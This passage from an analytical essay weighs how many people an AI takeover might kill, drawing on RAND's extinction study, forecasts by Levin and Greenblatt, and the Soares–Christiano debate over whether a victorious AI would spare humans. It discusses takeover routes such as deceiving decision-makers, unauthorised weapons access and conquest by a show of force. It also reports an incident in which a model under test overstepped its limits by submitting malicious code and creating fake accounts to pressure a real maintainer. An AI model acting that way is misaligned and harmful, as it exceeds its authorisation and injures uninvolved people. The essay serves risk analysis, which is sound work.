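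Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer still expects such a war to be "cataclysmic".

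The team worried more about pandemics. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, although a disease alone would probably miss communities that isolated themselves, and an AI would have to reach those some other way. The report's claim is weaker than Vermeer's. In the passages quoted by The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could neither determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

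Deliberate heating of the planet, which RAND calls malicious geoengineering, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough, because people could retreat towards the poles, but enough of the much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. According to the passages in The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but admits that AI's part in it is unclear. The danger exists with or without AI, and RAND could not show that AI would cause it to happen.

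The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up for a highly uncertain danger. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

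RAND's findings are about extinction and imply very little about expected deaths. Vermeer says a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not meet his team's threshold, because about 800,000 would survive and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that met every requirement except the fourth would also fail to cause extinction, but it could kill billions before its power supply failed. Those deaths would count in the formula's second term.

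Vermeer also says that none of his team's three scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true, but the team doesn't include industrial expansion, which could happen by accident.

### The rejoinder

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risks, answered RAND the following month. It objected that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI would use only three methods that humans already know about. It also noted that two of the researchers' routes to nuclear use were deceiving decision-makers and gaining unauthorised access to weapons systems. They treated both as serious risks and discounted them only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

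Its main objection is that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone in order to take over. A conqueror shows enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, which the Observatory calculates was about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had won control in a similar way, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Unlike the AI in RAND's scenarios, it wouldn't have to overcome a functioning human civilisation.

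One reader complained that this unfairly changed the standard and that the Observatory should have described a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. But RAND did not set out to study loss of control, and it is fair to point out that this omission could matter more than anything in the three scenarios. For example, isolated communities are a serious obstacle if a pandemic has to kill everyone before the AI's data centres stop running, but much less of one if the AI has centuries to find them.

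The Rotterdam figure is less useful as an estimate of deaths. It leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting, although the toll is still well below 0.1% of the population with them included. More importantly, the occupation was far deadlier than the conquest. The Nazis murdered over 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, more than 1% of the country's population. A surrender that follows few deaths is therefore almost no guide to how many people the victor will kill later. If the Observatory is right, the struggle for control may kill few people, and the death share depends mostly on what the AI does with its power.

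### All or nothing

Greenblatt's figures allow for many outcomes in which a large minority of people die. In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin argued that such outcomes are unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

His first argument is that people would fight back. For industrial expansion to kill billions as a side effect, he says, an AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about humans just enough to do this without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them afterwards. He thinks it more likely that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. If he is right, most of the deaths expected from industrial expansion would instead happen in a struggle for control.

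Levin also argues that human defences fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, after which massacres can follow. He expects the same of the armed forces, hospitals, electric grids and supply chains that would protect people from a hostile superintelligence.

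His third argument is an analogy with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. Similarly, Levin thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. A superintelligence able to do that could probably kill everyone many times over, just as nuclear arsenals went within a few decades from being able to destroy one city to being able to destroy tens of thousands.

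The airliner analogy is imperfect because everyone on a plane crashes together, while eight billion people are spread across the world and need not share one fate. But dispersal alone doesn't refute Levin, because the communities that RAND expected to survive a pandemic might make up a thousandth of humanity or less, and Levin groups a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions with extinction. A death toll near 50% requires something else, such as an AI that controls only some countries or one that stops killing once it judges that it is safe.

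In another online exchange, someone told Greenblatt that "around a billion" deaths seemed a suspiciously narrow range between the toll of an industrial accident and the death of nearly everyone. He answered that he had in mind very large wars, mass killing by an AI to slightly improve its odds of keeping control, and extreme environmental damage. An AI that ruled some nations might, for instance, decide that part of their population was more dangerous than useful. He guessed, with low confidence, that the tolls in such cases follow a log-normal distribution around a billion. In such a distribution, a toll of less than half the median is as likely as one of more than double it.

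Levin's historical comparison can also be read both ways. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, an intermediate share, but other countries' armies stopped it from killing more. After a takeover of the whole world, there would be no other armies to stop the killing.

Among past wars, small death tolls are common and larger ones increasingly rare, with no second peak. Researchers often describe this pattern with a power law, under which a war that has killed four billion people is as likely to reach eight billion as a war that has killed eight million is to reach 16 million. A power law can't hold at every scale, since doubling eight billion deaths would require more people than exist. Higher annual war deaths, as a share of world population, also seem to become rare faster than a power law predicts. On this evidence, extinction would be very rare. But these wars were between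 groups of humans, most of whom wanted territory or obedience, and none of whom could have survived for long if everyone else had died.

Levin also argues that a rogue AI may not be calculating at all. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. A future AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so the declining returns that might lead a rational AI to stop at 30% would not restrain it. But an AI in that state seems less likely to meet RAND's four requirements, which call for long concealment and careful follow-up. Some of these attempts would presumably fail after killing some people but not everyone.

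Linch's essay *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* is closer to Levin's view than to Greenblatt's. It warns that an AI's plans may include killing "most or all humans", and doesn't discuss or argue against the possibility that a smaller share would die.

### Levin's numbers

Levin's overall forecast for superintelligence, which is not conditional on takeover, has three parts:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of people surviving in zoo-like conditions
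- an 8% chance that it kills more than 1% of people but less than 99%
- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%.

He says that this comes to about 89% expected deaths conditional on takeover, without showing the calculation. The figure follows if a takeover happens in all of the first two groups and none of the third, and if the middle group loses about half of humanity on average:

(29% × 1 + 8% × 0.5) / (29% + 8%) = 33% / 37% = 89%.

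The result depends on how many of the low-death cases count as takeovers. Levin describes them as cases in which the AI is constrained or fairly well aligned, so he probably regards few of them as takeovers. But some AIs might seize power and kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the low-death group, the death share would be 33/47, or 70%. If they made up 29 points, it would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. The share could also be higher. If every case in the middle group were an attempt that people eventually defeated, nearly everyone would die in every remaining takeover. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree more about how often an AI could take over peacefully than about how many people AI will kill.

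Without conditioning on a takeover, the same numbers give expected deaths of about 33% of humanity, or 2.6 billion people. This total doesn't depend on which cases count as takeovers.

### What a 50% death share can mean

In one hypothetical forecast, a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of killing nobody. In another, a takeover is certain to kill exactly half of humanity. Both have a death share of 50% and four billion expected deaths.

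| Forecast, given takeover | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 4 billion | 50% |
| Certain death of half | 4 billion | 0% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 4 billion | About 25% |
| Levin, 2026 | About 7.1 billion | Up to 78%, including near-extinction |

The two invented forecasts are equally dangerous for a person picked at random, but not for a group. A family of four has a one in two chance of surviving intact under the coin flip, but only a one in sixteen chance if half of humanity dies at random. The difference is even larger for the species, because only the coin flip could cause extinction.

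Greenblatt's estimate lies between the two. He expects a takeover that doesn't cause extinction to kill about 35% of people on average, but his figures don't fully show how the death toll would vary from case to case. About a third of humanity might die nearly every time, or almost everyone might die in a third of these cases and almost nobody in the rest. The second possibility would be close to Levin's pattern, and the average would still be about 35%.

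## Whether an AI already in control would keep people alive

Once AIs hold all power securely, they have no military reason to kill anyone. Whether people survive depends on what the AIs do with Earth and whether they care enough about people to leave room for them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that they would not care enough, while Christiano, Greenblatt and MacAskill think there is a good chance that they would. The two sides agree on most of the physics but disagree about what an AI would still care about after its developers failed to align it.

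### The argument for extinction

Soares gave the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* and developed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI would have goals that it could achieve better with more matter and energy.
2. Earth and its sunlight are useful for such goals, and taking them would kill the people who depend on them.
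3. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first.
4. An AI would spare people only if it cared about them at least slightly, and getting it to do so is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

An AI could mine both Earth and the asteroids, so Earth doesn't have to be rich compared with the rest of the Solar System to be worth mining. Soares thinks the relevant question is whether Earth yields more energy than it takes to extract. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. In the supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* adds that an AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's rock into space probes. Even an AI that never touched Earth might freeze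 it by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

The biosphere holds little energy compared with what the Sun gives off. By Soares's figure, all of it holds about as much as the sunlight that reaches Earth in ten days. Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the Sun gives off that much energy in about 0.4 milliseconds. Burning forests might help an AI in its first weeks, but the boiling and the freezing are more dangerous because they would be side effects of far more valuable projects.

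The risk that people will build a rival superintelligence matters most while an AI is still gaining power. Soares thinks it would remain a reason to kill people afterwards, because taking them apart sounds easier than monitoring them all. One reader replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using little more than the resources needed to feed that person. Another thought it would be enough to destroy all technology, since eight billion people without it could not build a superintelligence, though most of them would starve. Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. If he is right, an AI already in control would have almost no reason to kill people to prevent a rival.

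The argument mostly depends on the remaining claim, that even slight caring is hard to produce. Soares did not defend this claim in 2023, and repeatedly told commenters that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for humans at all. He and Yudkowsky do defend it in the supplement, where *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They add that the book's title doesn't express certainty, and that they mean it the way someone might shout "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison.

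### The counter-argument

Christiano replied to Soares in a long comment in 2023. Greenblatt's notes and MacAskill's comments on the article by Hutchinson follow similar reasoning, which has three premises:

1. Sparing people would delay the AIs' expansion by perhaps a month, and cost them between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources they will eventually have.
2. At that price, a very small motivation to keep people alive is enough, unless something stops the AIs from acting on it.
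3. Some such motivation is likely, because it could come from several sources.

Greenblatt's figures of 85% for the motivation existing and about 70% for it existing and sufficing come from this argument. MacAskill goes further and says that only a tiny fraction of AIs need to care a tiny amount. His list of possible motives includes nostalgia, promises that the AIs made to win human allies, and a wish to keep people for scientific experiments. (The last would hardly be good news for the people.)

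Christiano mainly objects that Soares discusses the wrong quantity. If killing everyone gains an AI only a billionth of its eventual resources, almost any preference about humans, for or against, will outweigh that gain. The outcome therefore depends on whether AIs would have such preferences. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that humans spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

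He still thought that many people could die, but he considered wars between AIs, a violent takeover by weak AIs, or AI preferences that conflict with human survival more likely causes than literal indifference.

Yudkowsky has attacked a cruder argument, popular among people who want AI development to go faster, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point by noting that most people don't keep the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, though they easily could.

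This is right, but Christiano and Greenblatt don't claim otherwise. They argue that an AI would need less motivation to keep people alive if doing so took few resources, though it would still need some.

### What sparing people would cost

A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. The Sun puts out about 380 trillion trillion watts, which is 480 trillion times as much. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains, and people want more than food, but MacAskill estimates that the whole of present civilisation uses only one part in 10 trillion of the Solar System's resources. This roughly matches energy statistics, which show that humanity's power stations, vehicles, factories and heating use around 20 trillion watts, or one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

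Greenblatt thinks the larger drawback for AIs is delay, because they would have to expand more slowly to keep people alive. In his notes for Redwood Research, he estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also guessed that it would be closer to a month than a year. He said it would be more like hours or days if the views he associates with Soares's institute were right, but he finds those views implausible.

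Delay is costly because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Neither of them shows how to get from a month to a fraction of all resources, but a rough calculation is easy. Suppose that an AI which waited five billion years would lose everything it could otherwise have reached, and that the losses come at a steady rate. Then

- one year of delay costs 1 part in 5 billion
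- one month costs 1 part in 60 billion.

The loss from a month's delay is therefore well inside Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth. On the same assumption, a five-year delay would lose a billionth, and a delay of a little under two days would lose a trillionth. If the correct figure is one billion years instead of five billion, a month's delay would still lose only a twelfth of a billionth.

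How much an AI has to give up also depends on what it preserves. The estimates below use two different totals, so only estimates that use the same total are directly comparable.

| What the AI provides | Estimated cost | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with its oceans and living things | Probably less than 1 in a billion (Greenblatt) | Everything AIs will ever reach |
| Physical humans, for example in shelters | Less than preserving Earth (Greenblatt) | Everything AIs will ever reach |
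| Humans as uploads only | Perhaps 1 in a trillion, or less (Greenblatt) | Everything AIs will ever reach |
| Normal sunlight for Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion (Yudkowsky and Soares) | The Sun's light |
| Present civilisation | 1 in 10 trillion (MacAskill) | The Solar System's resources |
| The energy that eight billion bodies use | 1 in 480 trillion | The Sun's output |

For an AI that plans to use billions of galaxies, the light from one star is trivial, and almost all of the loss from sparing people comes from the delay. The sunlight matters more to an AI interested only in the Solar System, but Earth's share is still less than a billionth of the total. Letting that light through would also take some engineering. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so it would be hard to keep a gap in front of Earth, and that heat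 from the collectors would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

An AI that cares only slightly about people might keep them alive in shelters or as uploads rather than preserve the planet, because those options would take fewer resources. In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt guessed that keeping humans alive physically would take between one and a thousand times the resources needed for uploads. That gap seemed small enough that he didn't expect forced uploading to account for much of the risk, but he took the possibility of shelters seriously.

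### Care picked up in training

The most direct reason for an AI to spare people would be that it wanted them to live. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived. Many of the horses that remain are alive because some people like them.

Christiano thinks preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine the probability that it does being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Greenblatt thinks an AI is reasonably likely to have a small preference for respecting the wishes of existing beings, even if developers do no more alignment work than is good for business. One reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might learn a general norm against trampling on creatures that can suffer. Such an AI would have no interest in creating humans, but it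 would leave alone any it found, as it would a planet of octopus people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, that the right kind of caring is a narrow target. They doubt that AIs will acquire a preference for everything mentioned in their training data. Humans seem to pick up preferences this way, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is peculiar to our species, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes similarly objected that he was generalising from one example, and asked whether alignment wouldn't be fairly easy if he were right, since developers would only have to amplify the caring already there.

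That last objection is weaker than it looks. An AI willing to spend a billionth of the universe on people and the rest on its own projects is still almost completely misaligned. Developers might not be able to detect such a slight preference, let alone make it hundreds of millions of times stronger.

Several readers asked Soares why today's language models, which appear to care about people, aren't evidence against his view. He answered that predicting what a caring human would say is not much evidence of caring. One reader objected that developers also train these models to favour some kinds of response over others, which is at least a way of valuing something. Neither side had much evidence about how a model behaves when concern for people conflicts with a task.

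There is now some evidence, and it favours Soares. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was giving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 hacking exercises with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this run in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of this information, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm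 a real person, but it attacked just as often. Only an explicit instruction not to attack made a large difference, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a model can recognise that it would hurt a stranger without this visibly changing what it does. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether an AI in control would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, because attacking was the model's way of completing its task and restraint might have meant failure. A motivation far too weak to stop the attack could be enough when so little has to be given up. The experiments also cover only cybersecurity. Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never in a larger set of simulations, but they more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment.

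### Trade with humans and with aliens

An AI that didn't care about people might keep them alive if it got something in return, most obviously by trading with the people themselves. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

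The calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would do better still by seizing Sylvania's land. After the invention of the car, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their feed. In the same way, Yudkowsky says, a superintelligence could probably get more from a given amount of sunlight than humans could offer in exchange for it. His argument is convincing for an AI with no use for human labour. During the transition, however, AIs might still need people to run power stations, and trade would then protect at least some people.

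A less obvious reason for an AI to keep people alive is trade with aliens. An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet other civilisations, and some of them might offer it something in return for our survival. Even if the average alien had no interest in us, a few interested ones could be enough, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources. Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them, but he considers this a narrow and exotic outcome, and says most ways of doing it would involve a step that most people would call death.

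His second point is strong. An alien buyer who arrives in a hundred million years doesn't need the AI to have kept anyone alive until then, and storing a scan takes fewer resources than maintaining a shelter. A buyer who paid only for people who had lived continuously, in decent conditions, would give the AI a better incentive to keep people alive, but there is no particular reason to expect such a buyer.

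The reader of Greenblatt's notes who put the total chance of AIs caring even slightly at 10–15% attributed 5–10% to aliens and only about 1% to preferences from training. This reader thought that even kind aliens would need an unusual kind of kindness, because they would have to regret the loss of these particular humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Greenblatt acknowledges that nearly all other civilisations may have better uses for their money, but he thinks a tiny fraction of them could still pay enough.

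### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can never contact each other but can each work out what the other would do. For example, two civilisations might be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. In one, humans have kept control of their AIs. In the other, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has taken over and can kill or spare eight billion humans. The humans in the first civilisation want those people to live, and the AI wants more paperclips, wherever they are.

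The humans could adopt a policy of making some paperclips if, and only if, they conclude that an AI of this kind would spare its humans. If the AI can predict this policy, it has a reason to be the kind of AI that spares its humans. The two sides can't communicate or check that the other has kept its side of the deal, so each relies on its own reasoning about the other. On one interpretation of physics, the humans making the paperclips might also be in other branches of the quantum multiverse, where people solved the alignment problem.

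A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, requires less detailed predictions. An agent that thinks the universe contains many others who reason as it does can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. If it gives up a little to help other agents, its counterparts are probably doing the same, and some of them will be helping to achieve its goals. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters greatly to evolved civilisations.

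Simulations could influence even an AI that rejected all such reasoning. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that has just taken over the world can't be certain that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose that it gives this a one-in-a-million chance, and expects the reward for kindness to be worth a thousandth of all the resources it would otherwise have. Sparing people is then worth

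1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 billionth

of those resources, which is about sixty times what a month's delay costs on the rough calculation above.

Soares said in 2023 that evidential cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to look at it closely. The reader who gave aliens 5–10% gave only 1% to trade with humans in other branches, reasoning that if we fail at alignment, the branches where we succeeded are probably too rare to offer much. Greenblatt mentions further problems. The AI has to care about these arguments, and it might not take them seriously until everyone is dead. It could also get better offers to do something else with humans than to save them. Somebody might even reward the AI for hurting people as part of a threat, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

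Nobody can test these arguments, and it is hard to think of an observation that would change many minds, but they have a large effect on the estimates. Greenblatt's later breakdown gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to keep people alive. Someone who accepted that figure and all of Greenblatt's other inputs, but rejected every kind of trade, would expect a takeover to kill about 71% of people instead of 50%.

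### A billionth of the universe is still a galaxy

Greenblatt and Christiano express the resources an AI would give up to spare people as a fraction of its total. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought this was a mistake. If an AI can reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources is a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. The commenter doubted that an AI that cares only slightly about humans would give up so much for them.

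The commenter compared this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They would buy a few apples only if they also wanted variety or got tired of peaches. On this view, an AI's small motivation to keep people alive would normally achieve nothing without some additional feature.

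The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. The reader who gave the 10–15% estimate described an AI that counts killing one human as −1 and having a star for its own use as +1,000. Killing everyone scores −8 billion, as bad as losing eight million stars, so this AI would sacrifice the Solar System to avoid killing humanity. But a galaxy is worth 100 trillion to it, over 12,000 times as much as humanity. If a billion galaxies are in reach, a month's delay would lose it about a sixtieth of a galaxy. That is still worth about 200 times as much to it as humanity, so it would not accept the delay to keep people alive. The total number of galaxies doesn't affect its choice, because it compares only what it would lose with what it would save.

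Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources, however much that is, and that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety. An AI that merely preferred a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them would not have this motivation. He agrees that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would kill everyone, since it would have no reason to favour the creatures who were using the matter first. But he thinks favouring existing creatures is fairly natural, because humans do it. Even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

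The commenter accepted that this describes humans, and perhaps minds made up of many competing parts, but thought it a poor description of a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards. They also argued that slight preferences tend not to last through long projects. If an AI has to decide again at every stage whether to keep preserving Earth, and chooses to 90% of the time, it has only a 0.5% chance of preserving Earth through fifty independent stages. A model that chose to save humans when asked a quick question might therefore fail to save them over centuries. This wouldn't apply to an AI that decided once and built a separate system to carry out the decision.

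Greenblatt's answer removes the apparent error in his argument, but it also makes the 85% harder to defend. The argument now requires an AI to treat human survival as something like an obligation that grows as the AI gets richer, which is more than liking humans a little. Plenty of people treat some of their obligations this way, but nobody knows how often trained AIs would.

### Caring about something other than living people

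An AI might also care slightly about humans, but in a way that it could satisfy better without the existing ones. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an optimised replacement. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature. With unlimited technology, many of them would get rid of parasites and reduce the suffering of wild animals, and the result might no longer be nature.

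The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists many other ways things could go wrong if an AI cared slightly about people. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want could grant every wish, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It could enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It could put everyone's digitised brain in a simulation and not intervene, so that the first to master the environment became permanent dictators. It could decide that all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes. According to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an AI that valued humans as part of its own history might keep only preserved brains or a record of where our atoms used to be.

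These examples are stronger evidence that survivors could have a bad future than that no one would survive. People who live under the values of the 2020s forever are still alive, and so are people whose AI grants too many wishes, until one of those wishes kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking whether a small amount of caring would lead to flourishing. Keeping people alive is a lower standard, and a wider range of preferences could meet it. The examples of replacement humans, preserved brains and nematodes do count against survival.

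Greenblatt grants that AIs may have strange plans for Earth, but points out that keeping people alive somewhere else while carrying them out would take few resources. Plans for the people themselves are more worrying, and he includes these in his separate estimate for AIs that want to kill or alter humans.

He tested the idea that AIs might respect existing creatures by asking what humans would do if they met aliens who didn't want their planet turned into computers. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad as killing them. Another commenter answered with a planet of conscious beings who, as a culture, want to build a machine that will turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention, whatever the inhabitants wanted. The case is extreme but useful, because the humans in it would be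 acting out of concern for the aliens. An AI that cared about humans but strongly disapproved of how they lived might also feel entitled to intervene.

### Impatience, races and things nobody gets round to

Some AIs with a small motivation to keep people alive might be too impatient to act on it. If an AI values the same resources 1% less for every year it has to wait, it loses about 0.08% of the value of everything by waiting a month. That is about 800,000 times a billionth, and far too much for a small motivation to outweigh.

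Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of the value would be gone by the time they finished, and are more likely to accept a deal from humans. This is true of very impatient AIs, but an AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would lose only about 5% of the value by spending five years on a takeover, so it might well go ahead. That AI would spare people only if it had something close to Greenblatt's large motivation, which means being willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep them alive.

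Christiano worries more about races between AIs, and thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying for a month to protect the human habitat would set AIs back very little if they all did it, but it could be ruinous for one whose rivals kept going. Suppose two AIs control equal amounts of industry, and industry doubles every month. If only one pauses for a month, its share of the total drops from a half to a third.

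The competing AIs could agree to wait together. Both would lose so little by waiting that even a slight preference for human survival on one side might be enough to secure the agreement. But they would have to trust each other, and a reader of Soares's essay pointed out that AIs negotiating over how to divide the universe might forget to include humanity. Soares himself doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, that mostly removes what Christiano considers the most likely cause of extinction, and Soares's pessimism depends even more on his view that AIs won't care about humans.

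Finally, an AI might care slightly about people, know that it does, and never act on it. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely. Humans and their organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. A person who devoted a billionth of each day to something would have 86 microseconds for it, which is too short to do anything. AIs may be better at this because there could be so many of them. If there were a trillion AI workers, a billionth of them would be a thousand full-time staff.

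The AI would have to start supporting people early, however, when it had much less to spend. A billionth of today's world economy is around $100,000 a year. If AI-run industry had already taken over the farms, and food and shelter cost a dollar a day per person, this amount would keep eight billion people alive for about one second. To save them, the AI would have to spend a large part of what it had at the time, counting on resources from galaxies it would not reach for millions of years.

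## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have asked

Christiano, Greenblatt, Levin and Soares each give only their own view, so estimates from larger groups would be useful. AI researchers and forecasters have answered many survey questions about catastrophe, but most of their answers are hard to convert into expected deaths.

Expected deaths are hard to estimate from these answers, usually because the question only asks whether deaths would reach a threshold. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths are at least 10% × 10% = 1% of humanity, or 80 million people. They could be ten times higher, because the answer is the same whether the catastrophe kills 800 million people or eight billion. A second question with a higher threshold narrows the range. A question about "extinction or disempowerment" sets no minimum number of deaths, since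 everyone could survive being disempowered.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on various risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute asked them two separate questions about deaths from AI:

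- How likely is AI to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years?
- How likely is AI to cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000?

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. She also gives the medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' answers (16 superforecasters and only five experts). The table shows the forecasts for 2100 and two columns calculated from them.

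| Group | More than 10% die | Fewer than 5,000 survive | Near-extinction given catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 310–960 million |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 44–170 million |
| AI experts who best predicted others | 3% | 0.24% | 8% | 41–240 million |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% | 21–150 million |

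The low end of each range assumes that a catastrophe short of near-extinction kills 10% of people, and the high end assumes that it kills nearly everyone. Both ends leave out catastrophes that kill less than 10% and assume a population of eight billion.

The experts' 25% happens to equal Greenblatt's chance of extinction given takeover, but the experts' figure is conditional on a catastrophe instead. The tournament's catastrophe doesn't have to involve a takeover, and a takeover that kills few people doesn't count as a catastrophe.

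The ratio also depends on the date. For superforecasters it is 1% for 2030 and 4% for 2050, and for experts it is 6% and 22%. Participants apparently thought that AI would be able to kill a tenth of humanity well before it could kill nearly everyone. Some teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Even so, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to end in near-extinction than a nuclear one. They gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of one that causes near-extinction, a ratio of about 2%.

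Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Take three forecasters:

- Anna gives 2% for catastrophe and 1.8% for extinction, a ratio of 90%.
- Ben gives 10% and 0.1%, a ratio of 1%.
- Carla gives 20% and 2%, a ratio of 10%.

The medians are 10% and 1.8%, and dividing the second by the first gives 18%. None of the three holds that ratio, and the median of their individual ratios is 10%. The five-year limit is also a problem, because AI could kill 9% of the population in every five-year period for thirty years, more than 40% of people in total, without this ever counting as a catastrophe.

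Medians also don't show how high the highest answers were. Among the superforecasters and experts who put the chance of extinction by 2100 above zero, one in twenty said 37% or more. Those people alone would add nearly two percentage points to the group's average, about five times the superforecasters' median.

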